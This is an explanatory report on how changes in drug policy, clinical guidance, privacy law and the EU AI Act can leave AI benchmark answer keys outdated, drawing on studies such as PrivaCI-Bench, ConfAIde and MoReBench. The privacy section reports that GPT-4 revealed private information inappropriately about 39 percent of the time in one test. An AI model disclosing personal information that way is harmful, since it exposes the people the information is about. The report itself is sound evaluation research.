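The rankings also leave out benefits, which have to be considered when weighing harms. *Differences between users' and addiction medicine experts' harm and benefit assessments* describes a later German survey that covered both. Specialists rated the harms of 33 substances on five-point scales and their benefits on a three-point scale. The researchers also collected ratings from drug users, whose views a panel of only doctors would miss.

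### Later rankings

Researchers have since repeated the exercise elsewhere. In results published in 2015, a European panel of 40 experts again put alcohol, heroin and crack at the top. Alcohol also came first in an Australian ranking in 2019 and a New Zealand one in 2023. Most follow-up studies used the 16 criteria with only minor changes, according to *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies*, so these results are less independent than they look.

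Rankings also depend on which drugs are assessed. In the Australian ranking, fentanyls, a group of very strong synthetic opioids, were the most harmful drugs to users. The British panel of 2010 ranked crack first on that measure, but its list did not include fentanyl. A test question based on the British result would now omit a drug that has caused a great many deaths, even if every score in the original study was right.

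As with professional codes, the publication date can mislead readers about when the judgements were made. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics* drew on two groups of German addiction specialists, one of 101 and one of 36. It appeared in 2020, but the first survey ran from March 2016 to September 2017.

The 2010 scores are still in use. *Psychopharmacology of Methamphetamine in Relation to the United Kingdom Sentencing Guidance*, a 2026 paper, cites them as evidence that methamphetamine is considerably more harmful to users than amphetamine, but warns against treating them as sentencing tables.

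### Oregon's reversal

In November 2020 Oregon's voters approved Measure 110, which made possessing a small amount of any illegal drug a violation instead of a crime. From February 2021 a person caught with half a gram of heroin faced a fine of up to $100, which they could avoid by completing a health screening. In 2024 the legislature passed House Bill 4002, which made possession a misdemeanour again from 1 September. Someone who fails probation can now spend up to 180 days in jail. Counties may offer treatment instead of prosecution, so the current law differs from the one before Measure 110.

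Legislators were responding to public drug use and rising overdose deaths, not to any discovery that heroin was more dangerous than voters thought in 2020. Researchers disagreed about whether Measure 110 had contributed to those deaths. A 2023 analysis by Noah Spencer found that it had, but a 2024 study by Michael Zoorob and colleagues found no such link after accounting for fentanyl's spread through Oregon's drug supply.

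Possessing half a gram of heroin in Portland went from a crime to a violation and back to a crime, so the correct legal answer to a test item about it changed twice. The clinical advice, to offer treatment such as methadone or buprenorphine, stayed the same, as did heroin's position in any harm ranking. The answer to an item that asked only whether possession was "legal" would not have changed either, because possession was unlawful even under Measure 110 and was a federal crime the whole time.

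### Cannabis in US federal law

Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, with the tightest restrictions in Schedule I. Congress put marijuana there in 1970, so federal law recognised no medical use for it. In August 2023 the federal health department recommended moving it to Schedule III, after finding it had less potential for abuse than drugs in Schedules I and II. The Justice Department proposed the move in May 2024 but did not complete it.

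In April 2026 the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, moved only some marijuana to Schedule III. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) explains that his order covers marijuana subject to a state medical licence and any medicine approved by the Food and Drug Administration that contains plant-derived THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. Recreational use remains a federal crime, though 24 states and the District of Columbia have removed certain state penalties for it.

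Blanche did not need new evidence to do this because he used a power to carry out drug treaties, which allows an attorney general to choose a schedule "without regard to the findings" that the law normally requires. The official text of the order, *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), published by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), still discusses the health department's evaluation, though it was more than two and a half years old, and Blanche wrote that he had chosen the option closest to it. The Justice Department presented the order as a response to an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025.

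The answer to "Which schedule is marijuana in?" now depends on the product.

| Product | March 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana covered by a state medical licence | Schedule I | Schedule III |
| Marijuana from a shop licensed only for recreational sales | Schedule I | Schedule I |
| Marinol, a medicine containing synthetic THC | Schedule III | Schedule III |
| Cannabis with at most 0.3 percent delta-9 THC but more than 0.3 percent total THC | Uncontrolled, as hemp | Schedule I, under a definition of hemp due to change on 12 November |

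In the last row, the product's status changes because Congress redefined hemp, so a developer who watched only for decisions about marijuana could miss the change. A developer could also misread the schedule numbers. In 2020 a United Nations commission removed cannabis from Schedule IV of the main international drug treaty. That schedule adds restrictions to those of the treaty's Schedule I, whereas Schedule IV in US law is one of the least strict.

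The top row could also change back. A federal appeals court refused to suspend the April order while a lawsuit continued (Angell, 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). Opponents are asking the court to reverse the order (Reisman, 2026, *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*). If they succeed, medical marijuana could return to Schedule I because of a fault in the government's procedure, whatever the evidence about its harms.

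On 25 November the same court temporarily suspended part of the DEA's guidance on which businesses may trade with one another. National Law Review's *Where You Stand Depends on Where You Sit* (2026) notes that the suspension was not a ruling on the merits. An item about whether a licensed dispensary may buy from a particular supplier could therefore need an exact date.

A separate hearing, on moving the rest of marijuana to Schedule III, began in the summer, and DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page has transcripts of 11 days of it. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reports that the parties had filed their final briefs by 6 November and the judge had yet to decide. Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026) suggests the process could finish by the end of the year. Rescheduling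 would change the second row too, but it wouldn't make recreational use lawful.

All these changes affect legal verdicts, but not whether cannabis relieves a particular kind of pain or where an expert panel would rank it for harm.

### Opioid guidance and its misuse

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain in March 2016. It was written for primary care and excluded cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. Doctors were to avoid raising a patient's dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine a day or more, or to carefully justify doing so.

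The 2016 guideline's 90-milligram recommendation was about increasing doses. If a woman had taken the equivalent of 120 milligrams a day for six years, with good pain relief and no sign of addiction, the guideline did not require her doctor to bring her below 90 within the month. Many insurers, pharmacies and doctors nevertheless treated the number as a limit for everyone, and some patients lost their medication abruptly.

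The CDC warned in April 2019 that its opioid prescribing guideline was being misapplied, and revised it in November 2022. The new text describes how others had enforced rigid dose limits, cut doses too quickly and extended the advice to patients it did not cover. The CDC said these practices had contributed to untreated pain, severe withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. The revision took the dose numbers out of the main recommendations, although the supporting text still discusses the risks above 50 milligrams of morphine equivalent a day. The CDC also says that the recommendations are voluntary and should not replace a doctor's judgement about the individual patient.

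The correct answer about the woman is "no" under both versions. If a developer had taken the answer from an insurer's policy, or from what many doctors did in 2018, the answer key would have been wrong from the start. The 2022 revision would only have made the mistake easier to notice.

The clinical advice did change on short courses of opioids for acute pain. In 2016 the CDC said that three days or less would often be enough and that patients would rarely need more than seven. Its 2022 recommendation replaced those numbers with advice to prescribe no more than is needed for the expected duration of severe pain. State laws didn't automatically change with it. Florida has generally limited such prescriptions to three days since July 2018, or seven if the doctor documents a need. A Florida doctor who prescribes ten days of opioids because a patient seems to need them could therefore be following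 the CDC's advice but breaking state law.

New evidence explains part of the CDC's change. A 2021 study by Alicia Agnoli and colleagues found more overdoses and mental health crises among long-term patients whose doctors had reduced their doses. The revision also emphasizes the harm of leaving pain untreated more than before, which is closer to a change in how the CDC weighs harms. Unlike Oregon, the CDC did not restore an earlier rule, and it still advises doctors to try other treatments first for most chronic pain.

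### A drinking limit that disappeared

The US government's dietary guidelines for 2020 to 2025 advised men who drink to have no more than two drinks a day, and women no more than one. The next edition, published in January 2026, dropped both numbers and advised people to drink less for better health.

The evidence behind the change was mixed. In December 2024, a review by the US National Academies found lower overall death rates among moderate drinkers than among people who had never drunk, but also a higher risk of breast cancer. A draft federal report in January 2025 found that the risk of dying from alcohol began to rise at low levels of drinking. Experts who accepted both findings could still disagree about whether to publish a limit.

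A test that asks for the current federal daily alcohol limit for men can no longer accept "two drinks", which was correct in 2025. The new guidelines don't give a numerical limit, so a multiple-choice question would need an option that says so. The new edition changes only the clinical advice, not alcohol's legality or its place in the expert rankings.

### What AI tests cover

No published AI benchmark appears to use one of these drug rankings as its answer key, or to score opioid advice separately against the 2016 and 2022 CDC guidelines. Broader medical tests may include relevant items, such as CPGBench, whose ten-year collection of guidelines could contain both CDC versions.

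Safety datasets deal with drugs more directly, but usually to judge whether an answer helps someone cause harm or break the law. BeaverTails, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023, labels answers by type of harm and has a category covering drug abuse, weapons and banned substances. Most such items should age well, since instructions for making methamphetamine at home are unlikely to become acceptable. Items about cannabis may age less well. In 2023 a reviewer applying federal law could reasonably have marked an answer explaining how to buy marijuana from a medical dispensary as help with a crime. Since April 2026, a patient with the right state certification may have been able to make the same purchase without breaking federal drug law.

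## How have privacy rules changed, and what happens to tests built on them?

A doctor who sends a patient's HIV result to a specialist is doing her job, but she has probably broken the law if she sends it to the patient's employer. A test that only searched for sensitive medical terms would treat the two messages alike. Many privacy tests for AI systems therefore use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting.

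### From a flow to a label

The theory describes a flow of information with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves, such as consent or confidentiality). In the invented case of the bus driver, the doctor is the sender, the licensing authority is the recipient, the driver is the subject, and the information is about his seizures. The transmission principle is disclosure without consent to prevent serious harm. If the doctor told the driver's landlord instead, the disclosure would be wrong even if the other four parameters stayed the same.

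A developer produces an answer key by comparing each flow with a rule. The developer labels the flow "permitted" if the rule allows it and "prohibited" if the rule forbids it. Some tests add "not applicable" for flows the law does not cover. For example, the US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most health-care providers and their contractors, so it does not apply to a neighbour who gossips about someone's diagnosis.

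*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) points out that contextual integrity compares a flow of information with an established norm but does not determine what that norm should be, so the norm has to come from elsewhere. The paper's experiment shows how little a document reveals about the norm. The researchers gave seven configurations of commercial models 105 invented documents, mostly from a clinic, and asked how sensitive each one was and which roles, such as nurse or billing specialist, could see it. The models matched the researchers' sensitivity level for 78 to 86 percent of documents, but their exact list of roles for only 23 to 80 percent. Only one person wrote the reference labels, so some of the mismatches may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When they labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520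 access decisions changed.

A new law can therefore reverse a label while all five parameters stay the same. It can also change the right answer without changing the label. If the legislature requires the bus driver's doctor to report him, the disclosure becomes compulsory instead of optional, but its label would still be "permitted" in a test with these three labels.

### How PrivaCI-Bench gets its labels

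*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind. In its main task, a model classifies a case as permitted by a named law, prohibited by it or unrelated to it. Most of the cases concern HIPAA, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data) and the EU AI Act.

| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not applicable | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
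| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 | US court cases from GoldCoin, an earlier benchmark |
| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | None | Real cases for "prohibited"; privacy policies and invented vignettes for "permitted" |
| EU AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 | An online compliance checker |
| Various US laws | 11 | 58 | None | Cases listed by the American Civil Liberties Union |

These add up to 6,417 cases. Li and colleagues also give a total of 6,351, which is the sum without the last row and with 214 HIPAA cases, the number they state elsewhere.

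The labels from real cases are the best supported, because a judge or regulator decided each case. The "permitted" labels for the GDPR are weaker because Li and colleagues treat the published privacy policies of large technology companies as examples of lawful practice, reasoning that the companies wrote them carefully to meet regional standards. One of the two collections of policies dates from 2016, two years before the GDPR began to apply. The team kept only policies from that collection that had links to GDPR provisions, but a policy can address a provision without complying with it.

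The AI Act was so new that there were no cases to collect. Li and colleagues worked through 3,000 combinations of answers in a compliance checker, an online questionnaire that asks, for instance, whether a system is on the EU market and whether it does anything on a list of banned practices. The answers determined the label, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a short story to fit each combination. The checker is part of a website run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, although they call it official.

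The story does not always contain the fact that determined its label. In the paper's example, the label is "prohibited" because the questionnaire answers include biometric categorisation and social scoring, but GPT-4o's story mentions neither. It describes EmotionSense, a system that reads emotions from faces for uses such as customer service and health care. The AI Act bans emotion recognition mainly in workplaces and schools, so a careful lawyer who read only the story might well disagree with the label.

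Three of the paper's authors checked a random sample of 30 cases for each of the three main laws and agreed with at least 96 percent of the labels. This suggests that copying errors are rare, but the authors were checking their own work, and the paper describes no plan to check the labels again when the laws change.

### What the models scored

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini did best on the GDPR cases, at 92 percent, though a model that always answered "prohibited" would score 78 percent. DeepSeek R1 did best on HIPAA, at 89 percent, and QwQ-32B on the AI Act, at 78 percent. Mistral-7B, a small model, recognised fewer than 8 percent of the permitted AI Act cases. It labelled nearly all the "not applicable" cases correctly because it chose that answer so often.

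When Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B search the text of the regulations, its score rose from 78 to 88 percent on HIPAA but fell from 85 to 77 percent on the GDPR and from 61 to 54 percent on the AI Act. They attribute such losses to irrelevant search results. Accuracy improved consistently when they gave models the applicable passages and the five parameters of each case directly. But the passages came from a stored copy of each law. If a law changes, a model given the old copy may match the old answer key better than one given the current text.

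Other researchers still use these labels. In October 2026 Thornton and colleagues ran newer models on the 214 HIPAA cases. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, matched 87.8 percent of the labels but permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that the key prohibits (Li and colleagues count 19). Thornton and colleagues do not report checking the key against current law. With only 20 prohibited disclosures, each outdated label among those 11 would account for five percentage points of the model's error rate on them.

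### Labels based on what people expect

A developer can also build a privacy test without basing it on law. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes tests grounded in statutes, such as PrivaCI-Bench, from those built on invented social situations, such as ConfAIde. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues released ConfAIde in 2023 and took some of its expected answers from people's ratings of how acceptable various disclosures were. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) cites ConfAIde's finding that GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately about 39 percent of the time.

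Amending the GDPR would not make ConfAIde's answers outdated, but a change in people's expectations could, and nobody publishes such a change with a date. IDP-Bench has 97 stories about information that involves several people at once, including group photos, contact lists and meeting notes written by AI. The correct answer to whether sharing would be appropriate is always no. If office workers come to expect that AI notes will circulate after every meeting, some of those answers could become outdated, and the only way to find out would be to ask people again.

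It can also be unclear whose expectations a test records. For MPCI-Bench, Wang and Zhang had GPT-4o invent two situations for each photograph, one where sharing it would be appropriate and one where it would not. This improves on a test where the answer is always no, because a model cannot do well by refusing everything. But the labels began as one model's judgement of what is appropriate. Five annotators checked 50 of the 2,052 stories. In 92 percent of cases, their majority view matched the automated judgement of whether a story fitted its assigned context.

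### A HIPAA rule that applied for six months

In April 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a HIPAA rule on reproductive health care. It barred providers and insurers from disclosing records for use in investigating or punishing someone for seeking, obtaining, providing or helping with lawful reproductive care. Providers and insurers had to comply from 23 December 2024. On 18 June 2025 a federal judge in Texas vacated most of the rule nationwide, in *Purl v. Department of Health and Human Services*, after finding that the department had exceeded its authority.

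Suppose a woman travels to another state for an abortion that is lawful there. A prosecutor in her home state investigates her and sends the clinic a grand jury subpoena for her records. Does HIPAA let the clinic hand them over?

| Date of the request | Answer under HIPAA |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Permitted |
| March 2025 | Prohibited |
| July 2025 | Permitted |

The original answer became correct again, as it did for cannabis in Britain and heroin in Oregon, but here it took less than six months. A developer who revised the answer key each January would have changed it to "prohibited" in 2025 and left it wrong for the second half of the year. "Permitted" also means only that HIPAA allows the clinic to comply, and state law may still forbid it. Some states have passed laws that stop clinics from helping with such investigations, and HIPAA leaves stricter state privacy laws in place.

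This change has probably left PrivaCI-Bench's HIPAA labels intact. GoldCoin appeared in June 2024, so its court cases are older than the compliance date, and the Texas ruling restored the law that judges had applied in them. The stored text of HIPAA could be a bigger problem. Li and colleagues took it from Privacy Checklist, whose paper came out in August 2024, two months after the reproductive health rule formally took effect. If Privacy Checklist's developers downloaded the regulations that summer, a model that searches their copy could find a prohibition that is no longer in force.

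### The same data can be personal for one holder only

The EU's change came from a court's interpretation of an existing definition. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, decided in 2020 that the Board should have told people that Deloitte would receive their data. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in 2023, but on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice overturned the judgment and sent the case back to the General Court.

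Pseudonymisation means replacing names with codes. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that, under the Court of Justice's ruling, pseudonymised data can be personal for one organisation but not for a separate one that receives them and could not realistically work out who the people are. The Court rejected the Supervisor's argument that such data remain personal for everyone who holds them as long as someone has the key to the codes. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

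The Board still lost on its duty to tell people who would receive their data. That duty depended on whether the Board itself could identify them when it collected their comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could. A test item on this case would therefore need to specify whose duties it concerns. "Did the Board have to mention Deloitte?" and "Do data protection rules apply to Deloitte's copy?" concern the same flow, with the same five parameters, but can have different answers.

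The second answer also depends on whether Deloitte could realistically identify the commenters. None of the five parameters records this. A developer could add it to the description of the recipient, but the average GDPR case in PrivaCI-Bench is 58 words long, which leaves little room for such details. If the GDPR does not apply to a recipient's copy, the right label is "not applicable". Models can choose that label, but it is never the correct answer in the benchmark's GDPR cases.

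### What changed in the AI Act

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union published it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, education and policing. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), duties for the uses listed in one annex to the Act now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws begin on 2 August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. This delay should not reverse PrivaCI-Bench's labels, because a high-risk system was lawful under the original Act if its provider met the duties. But a rubric that gave a point for saying those duties apply to a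 recruitment tool in autumn 2026 would now be wrong.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also extends the legal basis for using certain personal data to detect bias in AI systems. The original Act gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems. A developer who tracked only amendments to the GDPR would miss this change because it amends the AI Act.

The amendment also added two prohibitions to the Act. One covers AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

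### One question on two consecutive days

An invented item shows the effect of that date:

> A company sells an app in the EU that turns ordinary photographs of real adults into realistic nude images without their consent. Is selling this app a prohibited practice under the AI Act?

The answer changed from no to yes on 2 December 2026, although the app, the photographs and the harm to the people in them were the same as the day before. On 1 December, none of the eight prohibitions then in application covered such an app.

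Relying on the date the amendment entered into force would have led to the wrong answer for more than four months, because the ban did not apply until December. News reports could mislead a model in the same way. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026), an article published that summer, gives the December date correctly but describes the practice in the next sentence as "now forbidden". A model that learned only the second sentence would have been wrong until December.

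The answer can be harder for a general image generator. William Fry explains that a product is not banned merely because it can make such images. A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to make them, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and the images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification.

| Product sold in the EU | 1 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
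|---|---|---|
| App designed to undress people in photographs without consent | Not prohibited by the AI Act | Prohibited |
| General image generator that readily makes such images and has no adequate safeguards | Not prohibited by the AI Act | Prohibited |
| General image generator with safeguards that reliably prevent them | Not prohibited by the AI Act | Not prohibited by the AI Act |

The second and third rows depend on what counts as adequate. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans, and The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The answer key for a borderline product may therefore need another revision even if the law stays the same.

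An app that the AI Act did not prohibit on 1 December could still be unlawful. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company would have had great difficulty justifying this use of it without consent under the GDPR. Child sexual abuse material was already a crime across the EU. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, the public sharing of sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm, and some countries already had such laws. If the item had been about whether the company was breaking any law, the correct answer would probably have been yes on both days. The app would also have been unacceptable on both days in a test based on social expectation.

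### The GDPR proposal is still a proposal

A separate bill would amend the GDPR itself, but the EU had not adopted it by early December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed on their negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has agreed on its own.

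Some answers would change if the bill passed in its present form. An organisation that suffers a data breach must now normally notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only when a high risk is likely. The correct answer is still 72 hours. A model that answers 96 treats a proposal as law, as does one that says the Leadbeater bill legalised assisted dying in England.

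People disagree about how much the bill would change the definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which relies largely on the privacy campaign group noyb, reports that the same text would narrow the definition, so that user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Both reports could be right if the definition keeps its wording but a new article restricts how it applies. Lewis Silkin presents that article as a restatement of *EDPS v SRB*, which would make it a smaller change than noyb fears.

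The critics' other objection would matter more to a benchmark's answer key. They say the bill would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, so they would not need consent. The answer on training a model on people's old social media posts without asking them could then move from "prohibited", or at least disputed, towards "permitted".

### How many items could these changes affect?

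Most of PrivaCI-Bench won't go out of date when privacy law changes. Of its 154,191 items, 147,840 are multiple-choice questions about the facts of a case, such as who sent the information, and those facts don't depend on the law.

For the remaining cases, the paper's data can set upper limits on the number of changed labels but can't support an estimate, because the paper counts cases by law and label, not by topic or decision date. The new AI Act prohibitions could only turn a "permitted" label into "prohibited", so they could affect at most 1,029 cases. The true number is probably close to zero, because the team generated its stories from a questionnaire that predated the ban, and a story about a newly banned app would exist only if GPT-4o happened to invent one. The 971 "prohibited" labels should stand if they were right to begin with, since the amendment rolled back nothing already in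 force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent online guide to it.

*EDPS v SRB* could affect only those of the 3,137 GDPR cases in which someone received coded data and could not identify the people concerned. There may be a handful of these or a few hundred. Someone would have to read the cases to find out, and in many of them 58 words may not be enough to tell.

The reproductive health rule could have affected at most the 86 permitted HIPAA cases, and any it did affect were outdated only from December 2024 to June 2025. Li and colleagues published their benchmark during those months.

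## When a standard changes, was the old answer wrong?

A test item is outdated when its keyed answer no longer follows from the current version of its reference standard. The answer may still have been right when the developer wrote it, depending on why the standard changed and what the test was meant to measure.

### Three reasons for a change

Sometimes new evidence shows that the old rule rested on a false belief. In the 1970s many doctors advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs. Later studies linked this position to sudden infant death, which meant the advice had been endangering babies all along. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised against the position in 1992.

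In other cases the facts stay much the same but people weigh values differently. When Donald Oken surveyed Chicago doctors in 1961, about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey by Dennis Novack and colleagues in 1979, 97 percent preferred to tell them. Treatment had improved in between, so this isn't a pure example, but doctors had also come to give more weight to a patient's right to know.

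An authority can also replace one defensible rule with another. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Either side works as long as everyone uses the same one. New York's five-day wait for lethal medication is partly this kind of choice, since no medical finding shows that five days is better than six.

We can tell these apart by asking whether the people who set the old rule would have dropped it if they had today's evidence but kept their own priorities. If so, the change came from evidence. Doctors who recommended stomach sleeping wanted babies to live, so they would have dropped that advice. If they would have kept the rule, the next question is whether people with today's priorities find it unacceptable or merely different. Most doctors now think it unacceptable to hide a cancer diagnosis from a patient who wants to know, but few Swedes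 think it was wrong to drive on the left before Sweden switched to the right.

Standards often change for more than one reason. The CDC's 2022 opioid guideline reflected both new evidence and a different weighing of harms, so the agency's earlier advice could be factually wrong on one point and differ only in how it weighed harms on another.

### A bank that followed the law of its day

British judges have disagreed about whether a later ruling can make an earlier belief mistaken. Between 1982 and 1985 the bank Kleinwort Benson agreed interest rate swaps (contracts to exchange interest payments) with four local councils. It paid them £811,208. According to Hales, in *Law of restitution*, both sides believed the contracts were valid. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that councils had no power to make such contracts. The bank recovered part of its money and sued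 for the remaining £423,094, arguing that it had paid by mistake.

The bank won its appeal by three votes to two in *Kleinwort Benson Ltd v. Lincoln City Council* (1998). Lord Browne-Wilkinson dissented, reasoning that if the law was settled when the bank paid, it had made no mistake, because "retrospection cannot falsify history". Lord Goff, in the majority, accepted that judges develop the law, but held that the law they state must also apply to earlier events. The bank had believed it was legally bound to pay, and that belief was false under the law as the court now stated it.

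Goff treated legislation differently because a statute normally takes effect only when it becomes law. So on either judge's view, New York's assisted dying law did not make the old answer wrong for July 2026. *EDPS v SRB*, the EU ruling on coded data, is a harder case. If a developer wrote in 2024 that coded data are personal for everyone who holds them, that answer was wrong from the start on Goff's reasoning, because the Court of Justice was interpreting a definition that already existed. On Browne-Wilkinson's reasoning, the answer would have been right when written only if the law had been settled, but it was unsettled because a lower EU court had ruled the other way in 2023.

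The UK Supreme Court reconsidered part of *Kleinwort Benson* in 2020. A majority led by Lords Reed and Hodge held that the time limit for such claims starts when the claimant could reasonably have discovered that it had a worthwhile claim, which may be before any court confirms it. Similarly, developers can often find out that an answer is in dispute, even though they cannot know a future ruling.

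### Following the standard in force

One position is that the correct answer is the one given by the standard in force at the time, because the test measures compliance. The best-known support for this view comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued in 1958 that whether a rule is law and whether it is a good law are separate questions. An answer key that records what New York law prohibited in July 2026 will still be accurate in 2040 if the test item gives the date.

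The strongest objection to such a test is that it rewards a model for following bad standards. Between 1945 and 1947 American doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all without their consent. Experimenting on patients without telling them was not unusual then, so a test built from common practice might have accepted the injections.

Hart would reply that recognising a rule as law commits nobody to obeying it. He thought that separating the question of whether a rule is law from the question of whether to obey it made it easier to condemn a bad law. His argument works for a benchmark if the developer reports the result as compliance with a named standard, but not if the developer presents it as a score for ethics.

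### Correcting earlier standards

Another position is that later standards often correct earlier ones, so an answer key can be wrong on the day a developer writes it. In the 1990s the US government's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had to decide whether it could judge experiments from 1944 to 1974 by standards that people may not have widely accepted at the time. Its *ACHRE Report* calls this the problem of retrospective moral judgment.

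The committee used three kinds of standard: basic ethical principles, and the government policies and professional rules of the time. The American Academy of Health Physics' *Professional Ethics* (1996) reprints the committee's six basic principles, which include not deceiving people, not inflicting harm and not treating people merely as means to others' ends. The committee did not think these principles were valid only in certain periods. By its reasoning, a 1946 answer key that approved the secret injections would have been wrong even then.

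The philosopher Allen Buchanan also defends retrospective moral judgements, arguing that they remain valid despite the passage of time and can deter future wrongdoing, according to *Human Experimentation*, a course summary from Queensborough Community College. Whether to blame anyone is a separate question. *The controversy over retrospective moral judgment* (Buchanan, 2017) recounts that the committee stayed divided over whether its report should judge individuals. A benchmark developer who copied the standard advice on infant sleep in 1980 would have produced a harmful answer key without being at fault.

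Courts sometimes make the same kind of claim about their own decisions. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on gay sex and said its 1986 ruling allowing such bans "was not correct when it was decided".

But the later authority can be mistaken. In 2022 the same court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision on abortion, and called it "egregiously wrong from the start". Many people who welcomed one of these corrections regard the other as an error, so an authority's verdict on its predecessor cannot settle the matter. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that moral progress is neither inevitable nor irreversible, so something other than its date must show that a change was an improvement. For example, people may have given up a false belief that they had used to exclude others. This answers the objection, but a developer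 then needs a separate argument for each supposed correction.

The committee's principles also give less guidance when they conflict. The committee held that any of them can override another, and that nobody can rank them in the abstract. Deceiving patients in an experiment that cannot help them violates several principles at once. But assisted dying can set respect for a patient's choice against the principle of not inflicting harm, and the list does not determine which should take priority.

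### Scoring the reasons

On a third view, neither present nor later consensus settles an ethical question, so a test should score a model's reasons and give credit for acknowledging disagreement. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) makes a philosophical case for part of this view. A benchmark needs a ground truth, and experts dispute whether ethics has one. The paper argues that benchmarking ethics is impossible if there are no moral facts.

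That conclusion is too strong. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) also reject moral ground truth as the measure, but they propose testing whether a model's reasoning is consistent and reasonable. The argument also doesn't apply to most legal items, since lawyers can usually check what a statute permits on a given date.

*MoReBench* (2025) tests reasons using criteria that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. Each of the 23,018 criteria has a weight from −3 (critically damaging) to +3 (critically important). To check for bias towards one side, the developers took 30 cases and had one group of experts write strong arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, while another group wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusion. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a statistically significant difference. The sample is small, but the result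 suggests that a new law would not by itself turn a high-scoring argument into a low-scoring one.

The test does apply some legal standards, though. About 8 percent of its criteria concern "harmless outcome", which the developers define as not giving illegal or harmful advice. A criterion that penalised a response for suggesting that a dying New York patient ask her doctor about lethal medication would have gone out of date in August 2026.

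The most serious objection is that a list of good reasons is also a consensus among its writers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write criteria for *MoReBench*'s dilemmas and compared them with the experts' lists. In the 100 cases where the experts' lists appeared most distinctive, the models included 2.26 considerations that the experts had omitted for every one that the experts included and the models omitted. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 percent of the experts' rubrics did not meet the benchmark's requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores for the same responses by an average of 18.4 points.

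Zhu and Lazar conclude that models reason about ethics better than *MoReBench* suggested. Some of their evidence is open to doubt. GPT-5.4 helped judge which considerations were unique to each side, and its own lists had the highest ratio of the 11 models. Lists from a model with only three billion parameters captured 81 percent of the experts' content, so either these considerations are common knowledge or the matching was generous. Still, the 18-point change shows that a reasons-based score depends heavily on the wording of the criteria.

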